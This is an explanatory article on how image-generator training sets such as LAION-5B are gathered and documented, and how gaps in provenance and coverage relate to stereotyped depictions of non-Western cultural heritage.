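# Data provenance and transparency in image training sets, and the fair representation of non-Western cultural heritage

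## What provenance, coverage and fair representation mean

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written request. It learns from captioned pictures, often hundreds of millions of them, which developers take mostly from the web. Few of these pictures carry a record of where they came from, who made them or who agreed to their use. Many researchers and heritage bodies consider such records necessary for depicting non-Western heritage fairly, without colonial or exotic clichés. Studies define "non-Western" differently, but the term usually covers everything outside Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. It should also include the Indigenous peoples of those places, since image models depict them in much the same way.

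In October 2023 Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West, published *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, an analysis of 3,000 pictures from the image generator Midjourney. Its journalists combined five subjects (a person, a woman, a house, a street, a plate of food) with each of six countries (China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the US) and generated 100 pictures per combination. Of the 100 Indian persons, 99 appeared to be men, almost all over 60, and 92 wore a turban or something similar. A sombrero or similar hat appeared in 99 of the 100 pictures of a Mexican person. Most of the Nigerian houses looked run-down. The American pictures were no more varied, with a US flag in all 100 pictures of a person.

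The analysis covered only one generator, as AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* pointed out, and all the prompts were in English. The Midjourney images, from 2023, are also out of date. But newer systems show the same pattern. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview for pictures of people of 206 nationalities cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 pictures, and in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa. Gemini, the newer model, produced it somewhat less often than DALL-E 3 (25.7% against 31.1%) but more often put joggers and soccer players in clothes unsuitable for sport.

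Rest of World's explanation was that the training data were skewed, but the journalists could not check this because Midjourney did not answer questions about its data. Almost every researcher they interviewed said the first step towards a remedy was greater transparency from the companies.

### How a model learns from captions

Each training example is an image-text pair, which is a picture and the words found with it. In most collections taken from the web, the words are alt text, the description a web page attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. Many large collections, including LAION-5B, which has more than five billion pairs, draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

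Most current generators are diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the version behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. In training, an encoder first compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, z. The training program adds random noise ε to that array, at a strength σ that depends on the step t. A neural network then receives the noisy array, the step and the caption c, and has to predict the noise. *Pre-trained Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Are Versatile Representation Learners for Control* (2024) gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible, on average over all pairs:

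‖ε − ε_θ(z + σ_t·ε, t, c)‖²

This is the squared distance between the true noise and the network's prediction ε_θ, where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, using the user's request in place of the caption. Later systems differ in the details but still depend on captions.

Image models learn from captions what a word looks like. A model learns a good deal about the word "Nigerian" from a masquerade captioned "Nigerian festival", but very little from a photograph of an office in Lagos captioned "team meeting". In principle, the model reproduces the full range of pictures that go with a word, but developers usually add a setting called guidance, which makes each picture match the request more closely and somewhat reduces variety. So if 99 of 100 generated pictures of Mexicans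 show a sombrero, this probably does not mean that 99% of the Mexicans in the training data wore one. Guidance may have exaggerated a cliché that was merely common in the data.

Recent models learn less from alt text than early ones did. According to *Lens* (2026), web captions are often short, underspecified and sometimes wrong, and training only on long machine-written descriptions gave the best pictures. For heritage images, a captioning model that receives only the pixels can describe a woman in a patterned robe in great detail, but any name in the alt text is lost unless the model recognises the place or the garment. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) gives the web text to the captioning model as context in some cases, and tags each caption with its origin. The tags do not record the history of the photograph.

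### The CLIP score

Dataset builders usually use CLIP, a model from OpenAI, to check automatically whether a caption fits its picture. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's two networks together. One turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. In each batch of 32,768 picture-text pairs, the networks learned to make the vectors of the true pairs similar and those of the more than a billion mismatched combinations dissimilar.

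The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If each vector had only two numbers, the picture of a clay pot might be at (3, 4), the text "a clay pot" at (4, 3) and the text "a racing car" at (4, −3). Multiplying the matching entries of the picture and the first text, then adding the results, gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths, 5×5, gives a score of 0.96, where the maximum is 1. The second text scores 0, because 12 − 12 = 0. If the vectors are first scaled to length 1, the division is unnecessary, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains.

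In practice, vectors have hundreds of entries, and a picture and a matching text score much lower than 0.96. In Alsudais's tests the average was about 0.33, even though each picture came from the prompt it was scored against. Small differences in score therefore matter when a dataset builder sets a cut-off.

A high score means that the pair resembles the image-text pairs in CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 terms. The base list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and other terms came from Wikipedia article titles and an English dictionary database. The search was therefore broad, but based on English. Alsudais tested prompts that named a country and mentioned no clothing, and found that generated pictures with traditional dress scored 0.335 on average, while the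 others scored 0.328. The gap is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and because the pictures were generated, it does not prove that a filter built on CLIP favours stereotyped photographs. It is still a reason not to treat the score as neutral.

### Provenance, transparency, documentation and consent

Discussions of training data often run these four together, although a dataset can have one without the others.

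Provenance is the record of where an item came from, who made it, who has held it and on what terms. Museums have long kept such records for objects. A photograph of a carved mask has its own provenance in addition to the mask's, and a web page may include neither. Transparency is what a developer tells outsiders about the contents of a training set and how the developer gathered them. A company could keep perfect records without publishing them, or publish an entire collection whose origins nobody knows. Documentation is the written account of a collection as a whole, including its sources, filters and totals. Consent is permission from someone entitled to give it, and for heritage the hard part is determining who that is. A photographer can license a picture of a ceremony without the agreement of the community that performs it.

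The open dataset MONET is transparent and well documented, but it provides less information about provenance and permission. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) reduced 2.9 billion raw pairs to 103.8 million, published the result, listed its sources and reported how many pictures each main filter removed. For about 65 million of the pictures, however, the source table leads back to Common Crawl, which shows where a copy was found but little about who made the picture or whom it shows. The team removed 2.4 million pictures from stock-photo sites and other blocked domains, but stated that such exclusions do not amount to legal clearance.

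MONET is nevertheless an exception. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, note that many leading developers release their models for download without the training data, and that all but a few don't disclose even the data's sources and size. A model that Zeng and colleagues trained only on public datasets still had a higher average score across five benchmarks than several much larger models. Those benchmarks test how well a picture follows a prompt and renders lettering, not how it depicts a culture.

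Coverage, also a property of the collection, is how much of the world's places, cultures and heritage it contains, and in what proportions. Counting pictures per country captures only part of this. Two collections could hold the same number of pictures of Egypt, but one might show almost only pyramids while the other also shows kitchens, offices and weddings.

### Heritage, and what makes a depiction exotic or colonial

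UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, has two main definitions of cultural heritage. Its 1972 World Heritage Convention covers monuments, groups of buildings and sites of "outstanding universal value". Its 2003 convention on intangible heritage covers practices, expressions, knowledge and skills, and the objects and spaces associated with them, that communities "recognize as part of their cultural heritage". The later definition gives communities a say in what counts as heritage. Anyone with a good photograph can check a generated picture of a temple for missing towers, but the community a ritual belongs to should decide whether a picture of it is fair and whether it should be pictured at all.

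The vocabulary for unfair depiction comes largely from the literary scholar Edward Said. In *Orientalism* (1978), Said argued that European scholars, novelists and officials had constructed "the Orient" rather than simply described it, presenting it as a single, exotic and unchanging place defined by its difference from the West. He called this "a Western style for dominating, restructuring, and having authority over the Orient", and his argument was about power as much as error. An exoticising representation reduces a culture to what looks strange, ancient or picturesque to outsiders. A colonial one shows the ruled from the ruler's point of view, as types or scenery. The two overlap but are distinct. An airline passenger in a pharaoh's headcloth is exotic, while a series of derelict Nigerian houses broadly fits a colonial picture of Africa without being exotic.

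In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) define exoticism as the exaggeration of certain features of a culture at the expense of accuracy. They treat it as present when those features persist whatever else the prompt asks for. To test for this, they generated 25 Stable Diffusion pictures for each of a set of prompts such as "Person from Libya getting groceries" and used CLIP vectors to measure their similarity to plain pictures of a person from that country. The similarity is low if clothes and setting change with the activity. It averaged 0.40 for the US, the UK and Australia, 0.74 for 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania, and 0.88 for Papua New Guinea. The pattern also appeared within rich countries. Prompts for Indigenous Americans in caps still produced feathered headgear.

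The gap is wide and visible in the pictures, but the measure is rough. A CLIP vector reflects the whole picture, so the number does not separate clothing from background. Ghosh and colleagues argue that CLIP adds no further bias because Stable Diffusion itself uses CLIP. That seems too quick, since a generator and a measuring tool that share a component may also share its bias.

Sameness alone also does not amount to orientalism. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied the wording that commercial systems add to users' requests and found the narrowest vocabularies for Switzerland and Finland, with words such as snow, chalets and fondue. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) goes further and proposes that the old division between West and East has given way to one between English-speaking countries and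 the rest. Its evidence is thin, with 396 pictures, one for each combination of 12 countries, 11 concepts and three models. Still, clichés about the Alps have a different history from clichés about Papua New Guinea, and Said's argument depends on that history.

### The claim as a chain

The view that provenance is a condition of fair depiction rests on several steps, which are easier to examine one at a time:

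1. Someone records the origins of the pictures in a collection.
2. With those records, researchers can measure its coverage.
3. Knowing the gaps, developers change the collection.
4. A model trained on the changed collection produces different pictures.
5. The source community, the people whose heritage the pictures show, finds them fair.

A condition is necessary if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. Petrol, for example, is necessary for driving an old car but not sufficient. Most advocates of provenance claim only that it is necessary for fair representation, though they sometimes talk about transparency as a remedy in ways that suggest it is also sufficient.

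The chain is not guaranteed to hold, and it can break at more than one place. Developers may know what a collection contains and still leave the gap in coverage unfilled. Aubin and colleagues knew that LAION-5B had a large non-English part but excluded it from MONET because they considered translation a more reliable route to multilingual coverage than noisy alt text. Translation adds text in other languages but not the images that accompanied the excluded alt text.

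Changing the training collection may also fail to change the generated pictures enough, because training images are not the only source of clichés. Commercial systems commonly use a language model to rewrite a request before the image model receives it. Urman and colleagues took original requests and the versions rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, and gave both to two open image models that do no rewriting of their own. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures, and marigolds and the Taj Mahal of the Indian ones, only with the rewritten requests. The bindi and the dhoti were distinctive of the Indian pictures with either version, so the image models also contributed to the clichés. The main experiment covered only four English-speaking contexts, but it isolates a cause that no record of the training images would reveal. Even if the pictures do change, the people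 they depict may not welcome them. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss participants tolerated stereotypes that matched their country's tourist image, while Ugandan participants feared that stereotypes would harm tourism in theirs.

None of this refutes the claim that provenance records are necessary for fair representation. A model trained on pictures of unrecorded origin would refute it if the source community nevertheless accepted the model's depictions. The claim would also be weaker if researchers could measure coverage well enough without provenance, for instance from place names in captions. An intermediate position is more modest than the usual claim and harder to refute. On this view, records are neither necessary nor sufficient, but they reduce the work in later steps and make mistakes easier to find.

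## LAION-5B: how a set of five billion images was gathered and described

LAION-5B makes it possible to examine how origins are recorded, the first step of the chain, because its creators published both the data and the method. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released the dataset in March 2022 with money from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Until then, the largest collections of image-text pairs belonged to companies that did not share them. The paper *LAION-5B*, by Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, recommends the dataset for academic research only and advises against using it in products without careful checks. *Models All The Way Down*, a visual investigation of the dataset by Buschek and Thorp, reports that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were nonetheless both trained partly on LAION-5B.

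### From web pages to links

The LAION team started from Common Crawl, which has archived the web since 2008. Each of its roughly monthly snapshots covers about three billion pages. The team searched the snapshots' metadata files for HTML image tags and kept only images whose tags included alt text. This step excluded most images, since fewer than 40% of images on the web have alt text, according to Buschek and Thorp.

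Google's language detector, CLD3, then sorted the alt texts into English, other languages and no clear language. Those in the last group were mostly short texts, such as product and place names.

About 300 small rented computers downloaded the images. The team dropped every pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, as well as oversized images and repeated addresses. The effect of the five-character rule depends on the script. The Chinese names of the Great Wall (长城) and the Terracotta Army (兵马俑) have two and three characters, so a photograph captioned only with one of these names would have failed the test, although it would have passed with the English name.

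The team filtered mainly with CLIP. It computed the cosine similarity of picture and text for each remaining pair and removed English pairs that scored below 0.28. For all other pairs, it used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26. Of about 50 billion pairs, 5.85 billion (roughly 12%) remained. These were 2.32 billion English pairs, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages and 1.27 billion in no clear language. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that this filtering passed CLIP's biases on to the dataset.

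Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of the pairs scored within 0.01 of the threshold, so raising it by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million. Accounts differ on how the team chose the threshold. In *LAION-5B*, the announcement of the dataset, Beaumont (2022) wrote that the team inspected test results by eye, whereas Buschek and Thorp describe a comparison of trained models on standard benchmarks. Neither account mentions checking which places or cultures a different threshold would have affected.

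Buschek and Thorp also found that most of the highest-scoring pairs combined a picture containing writing with alt text that repeated it. A presentation slide with the words "Great Zimbabwe" on it would therefore probably outscore a photograph of the ruins.

LAION published a table of links, with one row per image-text pair, rather than the images themselves. Anyone who wanted to train a model had to download the images from their original addresses, which took about a week with ten computers.

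### What happens to one museum photograph

Suppose a European museum's website has a photograph of a beaded mask from Cameroon. On the page, the museum names the carver and the village, and explains that a colonial officer took the mask in 1908. It also credits the photographer, states the licence and asks visitors not to copy the picture, because the society that owned the mask showed it only at funerals. The alt text is "Beaded wooden mask with carved headdress", and the image-text pair scores 0.31, enough to pass the filter. The example is invented, but the columns are those Beaumont listed for the released dataset.

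| Information | In LAION-5B |
|---|---|
| Address of the image file | Kept |
| Alt text | Kept |
| Width and height | Kept |
| Address of the museum's page | No column |
| Carver and village | No column |
| How the mask left the village | No column |
| Photographer and licence | No column |
| Request not to copy | No column |
| CLIP score | Added |
| Estimated probability of a watermark | Added |
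| Estimated probability of unsafe content | Added |

The names of the carver and the village would survive only if someone at the museum had included them in the alt text. Losing the page's address probably does the most damage, because a researcher could have used it to find everything else. The team had this address at the start, since the image tags came from archived pages. The image file's own address often contains the museum's name, but it may point to a separate file server.

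LAION could also have kept the licence information. LAION-400M, the smaller dataset that preceded LAION-5B, had a column for any Creative Commons licence found in the image data, but the column list for LAION-5B does not include one. In the announcement, Beaumont wrote only that the images were "under their copyright", leaving each user to find out who holds the copyright.

Links also stop working. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, checked a large number of LAION-5B's links in late 2023. He told Hendrix (2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*) that about 30% were dead. Thiel was looking for illegal images, which websites tend to delete, so links to museum photographs may well last longer. When a link dies, there is usually no other way to trace the image to its source, even though it still influences any model already trained on it.

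### What LAION's datasheet answered

Electronics manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component, listing its operating characteristics and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for training data. Their questions cover why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned or labelled, what uses suit it, and how it will be distributed and maintained. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also opposed automating the answers, because they wanted dataset creators to think about the questions before collecting any data.

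Gebru and colleagues wrote that a datasheet is not a tool for tracking provenance and does not prove what a dataset contains. A perfect datasheet for LAION-5B could report that most rows lack a maker's name, but it would not supply the missing names.

One of their questions is whether a dataset is representative of the larger set from which it comes, for example in geographic coverage, and how the creators verified this. If it is not representative, they should explain why. This compares the dataset only with its source, so a dataset that matched Common Crawl exactly would satisfy the question even if it contained very little from Chad.

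The appendix to *LAION-5B* contains a datasheet with 59 questions and answers. On representativeness, the team replied that the dataset was drawn from Common Crawl and included 5.8 billion of its more than 50 billion images. They did not say whether those images were representative or mention geography. Asked whether any information was missing from individual items, they answered "No." That answer is defensible if an item is defined as a link and its alt text, but it is wrong for someone trying to find out where the mask came from.

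The team was more open about consent, acknowledging that it had not notified anyone in the pictures. It argued that website owners used robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, to consent to crawling, but conceded that the people in a photograph might not have agreed to its upload. By this reasoning, whoever ran the museum's website consented on behalf of the photographer, the carver and the village. People who found their own pictures with LAION's search tool could ask the host website to delete them or ask LAION to remove the links.

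The team did not save the data from before filtering, so researchers cannot simply compare the roughly 44 billion rejected pairs with the ones that remained. To find out whether the filter removed a larger share of African pictures than of European ones, they would have to repeat much of the work, starting from Common Crawl.

Schuhmann and colleagues wrote in LAION-5B's datasheet that data from the internet "mirrors the broader biases of society". This explains only part of the dataset's skew, because the web is not a proportionate sample of society's pictures and LAION-5B includes only some of the web's images. LAION chose to require alt text, set a minimum length for it and apply a CLIP threshold.

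### Shops, slides and search engines

Buschek and Thorp calculated that looking at every picture in LAION-5B for one second would take 781 years of full-time work, so they counted how many image-text pairs came from each site instead. Nearly 155 million, or about one in forty, came from Pinterest, a site where people collect pictures. Another 140 million came from Shopify, which hosts online shops, and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations.

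These sites host many images and supply a lot of alt text with them. SlidePlayer seems to fill it in automatically with the words on the slide. Pinterest took its captions from alt text, so its users learned to write it. Shop owners on Shopify often write it to rank higher in search results, which produces captions like "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". Buschek and Thorp conclude that LAION-5B reflects how search engines see the world more than how people do.

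They did not look at heritage in particular, but their finding might apply to it. A shop that sells replica masks has a commercial reason to write alt text, and to use the words its customers search for, such as "tribal" or "exotic". A small museum in Cameroon has less reason to do so, and may have no website. If this is common, many of the captions from which a model learns the word "mask" come from people selling decorations. Nobody can check this properly without knowing which page each picture came from.

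Languages are unevenly represented too. Buschek and Thorp counted 1.6 English captions for every English speaker in the world, but only one Swahili caption for every 35 Swahili speakers. In Beaumont's statistics, the ten most common languages after English were Russian, French, German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch and Polish. Norwegian came next with 49 million captions, ahead of Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian.

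I would be a mistake to rely on the exact numbers, however.

CLD3 labelled 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers. Buschek and Thorp looked at a selection and found that most were in English or some other language. The Norwegian total may be inflated in the same way.

Buschek and Thorp trace part of the English dominance to Common Crawl, where about 45% of websites are mainly in English. They write that LAION's creators knew Common Crawl represented languages and cultures unevenly but considered this workable for a research project. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, the developers of Stable Diffusion then narrowed the selection further by using the English pairs and two smaller subsets, one chosen for high resolution and the other for visual appeal.

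To select appealing pictures, LAION trained a scoring model on human ratings, many of them from a website for photography contests. Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the US, Canada or Europe. Their taste influenced which pictures the image generators learned from, though their locations do not prove that they marked down pictures from elsewhere.

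### The withdrawal and Re-LAION

In December 2023 Thiel reported that he had identified 1,008 links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. He started with pictures that LAION's classifier had rated as probably unsafe and submitted their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. Thiel then used the CLIP vectors of confirmed images to find similar ones, as he explained to Hendrix.

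The investigation depended on information LAION had published, especially the safety scores and vectors. Anyone investigating heritage images would have less information to use, because the dataset has no column for place or community and no organisation supplies a list of known images to match against.

LAION (2023) took its datasets offline on 19 December, describing the step as temporary. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford Internet Observatory also wanted anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned. LAION had no control over this, and it says in *Questions, answered* that it cannot act on old releases that circulate through file-sharing networks.

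On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B. Child-protection organisations had supplied lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from a file or an address. LAION compared these with its own records and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. The total includes Thiel's 1,008, and many of the other links probably no longer worked. LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children.

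Re-LAION-5B has about 5.53 billion pairs and comes in two versions, the stricter of which excludes most sexual content. Researchers must state their affiliation to get access. The documentation still doesn't fully explain why the dataset shrank. LAION describes removing about 176 million pairs at most, but the new total is some 320 million lower than the old one. None of the changes added information about makers, places or rights, so the entry for the mask would be no more informative than before.

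### Whether openness was punished

LAION's main dataset was unavailable for eight months because outsiders could inspect it. Companies that kept their training data secret faced no comparable investigation, although Thiel suspected that their models had the same problem to varying degrees. A developer could reasonably conclude that publishing a dataset has only disadvantages. If so, demands for transparency may end up discouraging it, and researchers who study how image models depict other cultures would have even less data to examine.

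The argument is somewhat persuasive, but it leaves out LAION's own role. 404 Media found public chats from before the report in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that their data contained such images. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out all known abuse images by consulting a child-safety organisation during collection. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) also quotes him as saying that a scrape of the whole internet should not have become public "without a lot more rigorous attention". LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from the press only a day before publication.

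Openness also made the repair possible. Outsiders found the links, LAION removed them, and other researchers can compare the two versions. With a secret dataset, the public would have to trust the company's claim that there was no problem or that it had been fixed. Thiel concluded that closed training sets should also be open to public audit. Such audits would remove the unfair advantage of secrecy without excusing anyone who publishes harmful material.

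Voluntary disclosure has so far declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of AI developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data is among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. The two scores are not exactly comparable because the 2025 edition added criteria and companies. There is also no evidence that LAION's experience caused the decline, since fear of copyright claims and competitors would be reason enough for secrecy.

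Little public information is available about the leading image generators. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked first in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which is based on blind votes by users, and a Google model was also in the top five. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the transparency index assessed OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, but neither company's image models. The index did rate Midjourney V7, using a report that the index team had to prepare itself. Midjourney scored 14 out of 100 and shares no information about its training data, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

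More is known about some older systems. According to PetaPixel, Google confirmed that it used LAION data for the first version of its Imagen generator, and the developers of the early Stable Diffusion models named the subsets they used. EU law now requires some disclosure from developers, but a researcher who wants to know how many pictures of Cameroon a current commercial generator was trained on will probably have to count them in an open dataset such as Re-LAION-5B and guess how similar that dataset is to the generator's training data.

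## Counting countries in captions: the audits of 2025 and 2026

LAION-5B and Re-LAION-5B have no column recording where each picture was taken, which makes their coverage of different countries hard to measure. A researcher who wants to count their pictures of Cameroon first has to work out which ones those are, using clues from the picture itself, the data stored in the image file, the web address or the caption.

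The pixels of an image are often a weak clue to its country. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) tested several programs that guess a country from pixels. GeoCLIP, the best of the specialised ones, was right for 60% of hills but only 20% of kitchens and 10% of jewellery. These specialised programs work best on street views. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that accepts pictures and text, did better, and better still with the caption. The test favours captions, though, because the researchers took the place named in the caption as the right answer. If the caption of a Moroccan rug mentioned only the shop in Leeds that sold it, a program that answered "Morocco" would be marked wrong. Large commercial models are now good at locating photographs, but Basu and colleagues had no reliable way to check them on web images whose true location was not recorded.

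Image files often lack reliable location data, and web addresses can be misleading. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) point out that a .uk address is linked to Britain and a .com address to no particular country, but neither shows where the content was made. A British newspaper's website, for example, has photographs from all over the world.

That leaves captions, in which place names can be ambiguous. "Buffalo" can mean a city or an animal, and "Cambridge" can mean a city in England or Massachusetts.

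### How Basu and colleagues assigned captions to countries

Basu and colleagues chose 20 everyday things that exist almost everywhere. Nine were buildings and rooms (house, apartment, bedroom, kitchen, toilet, living room, office, hotel, shop) and six were landscapes (mountain, hill, lake, beach, island, valley). The others were car, road, jewellery, wedding dress and flag. For each word, they took up to a million image-text pairs with that word in the caption from each of three English-language datasets: the English part of Re-LAION-5B, DataComp1B (also drawn from Common Crawl) and Conceptual 12M (CC12M), which Google collected with its own crawlers. They also took smaller samples of Re-LAION captions in Spanish, Japanese, Greek and Hindi, which they machine-translated into English.

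They call their method extract-retrieve-predict:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, extracts the main place name from a caption, or answers "no" if there is none.
2. A search finds the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a large database of place names and their countries.
3. Gemini receives the caption again, together with these matches, and chooses a country.

For the caption "Car on Rent in Vadodara with Driver", for instance, the model should extract "Vadodara", find it in GeoNames and answer "India".

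The researchers compared the method with string matching, which looks for known place names in the text. Precision is the share of a method's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the places actually present that it finds.

| Test set | String matching (precision / recall) | Extract-retrieve-predict (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 LAION captions labelled by hand | 0.90 / 0.28 | 0.91 / 0.93 |
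| About 57,000 captions with a new place name inserted | 0.24 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.91 |
| 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with low GDP | 0.13 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.91 |

Basu and colleagues say that string matching finds most places but also reports many that are not there, because it ignores context. The results of the second and third tests fit this explanation, but the published figures for the real captions show the opposite pattern, which is hard to explain. The new method did well on all three tests. The third test is meant to check that the method also works for countries such as Botswana, Yemen and Tajikistan, but it uses Wikipedia sentences, which are much tidier than alt text, so the method may do less well on real captions from those countries.

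An image whose caption includes the word "house" may show the people inside rather than the house itself. To remove such pairs, the team showed each of about 600 images per word to three paid annotators and used the majority answers to train a classifier on CLIP vectors. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88, compared with 0.69 for CLIP without this training.

Gemini was instructed to answer "no" if a caption contained only a continent or a vague region such as the Caribbean, so "African mask" counts as having no location, while "American flag" counts towards the United States. If people label African things by continent more often than European ones, which seems likely, the method undercounts African countries.

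### What they found

On average across the three English datasets, the US, the UK and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that had enough information to assign the image to a country. Africa, where nearly a fifth of the world's people live, accounted for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. Twelve of the 15 most frequent countries were the same in all three datasets, although Google had gathered CC12M separately.

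The correlation between a country's share of captions and the size of its economy (GDP) was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. In Re-LAION alone, the correlation was 0.84 with GDP but only 0.26 with population. Houses were an exception, as their correlation with GDP was only 0.28. Europe had 61% of the houses that the method could place, and one of the sample captions advertises a "4 bed detached house" in Rochester. Property websites may have distorted this count, because people selling houses have good reason to state the location.

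Landlocked countries have few beaches, so equal numbers for every country would not be a sensible target. For eight of the 20 things, Basu and colleagues therefore compared the captions with real-world figures. They counted a country as underrepresented if its share of the captions was less than two thirds of its real share. In Re-LAION, 33.8% of countries were underrepresented on average, often including Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti. Some of the real-world figures are crude. Basu and colleagues used average elevation for the number of mountains and exports for the amount of jewellery, but exports are a poor measure of what people in a country wear.

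The regions represented vary with the language of the captions. South America had 26.4% of the located Spanish captions, while Asia had 70.4% of the Japanese and 92.6% of the Hindi ones. This suggests that leaving out captions in a language also removes pictures of the places where people speak it. Africa's share stayed low in all four languages, between 1.0% and 3.8%. However, Basu and colleagues did not test Arabic, Swahili or French captions, which one would expect to accompany more pictures of Africa.

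### More pictures, but not always more variety

To measure how varied each country's pictures are, Basu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different pictures a collection contains. They turned each picture into a CLIP vector, recorded the similarity of every pair in a table K, divided the table by the number of pictures N, and computed

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/N, a set of numbers that add up to 1 and show how the collection divides into groups of similar pictures. Four identical pictures score 1, and four completely different ones score 4. If there are two identical pictures of a temple and two identical pictures of a bus, and the temple and the bus have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is 2.

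The correlation between a country's number of pictures and their variety averaged 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp1B, so countries with more pictures usually, but not always, had more varied ones. Norway had 715 pictures of roads, with a variety score of 8.8, while Mexico had 274, with a score of 14.0. The Norwegian pictures mostly showed roads through scenery. The Mexican ones had more people and cars in them, and their captions often concerned the police, the state and migrants. A high variety score therefore does not guarantee a fair portrayal. The analysis left out any country with 100 or fewer pictures of a given thing, which probably excluded many of the countries with the poorest coverage.

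The team then tested Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early version trained only on the English part of LAION-5B. They generated 250 pictures for each combination of thing and country, with prompts such as "photo of a car in India", and compared them with real pictures from the dataset that had short captions. Precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, was moderate to high. Recall, the share of real pictures that resemble a generated one, was close to zero. The generated pictures therefore looked realistic but covered almost none of the variety in the real ones.

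This was true on every continent, so a shortage of training pictures cannot be the whole explanation. Re-LAION's sample had 30,818 American kitchens and 144 Moroccan ones, yet the generated American kitchens were more alike (1.7 against 2.5). Part of the variety in the Moroccan pictures came from mistakes, since some did not show a kitchen. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their short prompts may account for some of the low recall. Guidance, which reduces variety, could be another cause.

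The images of Indian cars are a bigger problem for the idea that better coverage leads to fairer pictures. The real photographs the model could learn from showed many kinds of car, but its generated images tended toward a cliché of old, dilapidated cars.

Stronger evidence that training data affects a model's output comes from a study of gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic labelling to find nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, and record their apparent gender. For more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they compared the proportion of women in the training pictures with the proportion in pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. The proportion in the training pictures explained about 64% of the variation in the generated ones. The same analysis for race and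 ethnicity was inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

### How much the missing place names could hide

All the percentages for countries and continents leave out captions without a usable place name. In the English part of Re-LAION, these were 55.1% of the sample. Of the other 44.9%, Africa had 3.7%, South America 1.6% and Oceania 4.4%, which makes 9.7% together. If the sample is treated as one pool, the three continents' share of all the pictures has these limits:

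- If none of the unplaced pictures is from there, the share is 0.449 × 9.7% ≈ 4.4%.
- If all of them are, it is 4.4% + 55.1% = 59.5%.

The calculation is approximate. The continental shares are averages over the 20 things, while the 55.1% apparently is not. With the plain average of 50.4% instead, the limits would be 4.8% and 55.2%. Neither version corrects for Gemini's mistakes. The three continents also don't match the non-Western world, since Asia is missing and Oceania includes Australia and New Zealand.

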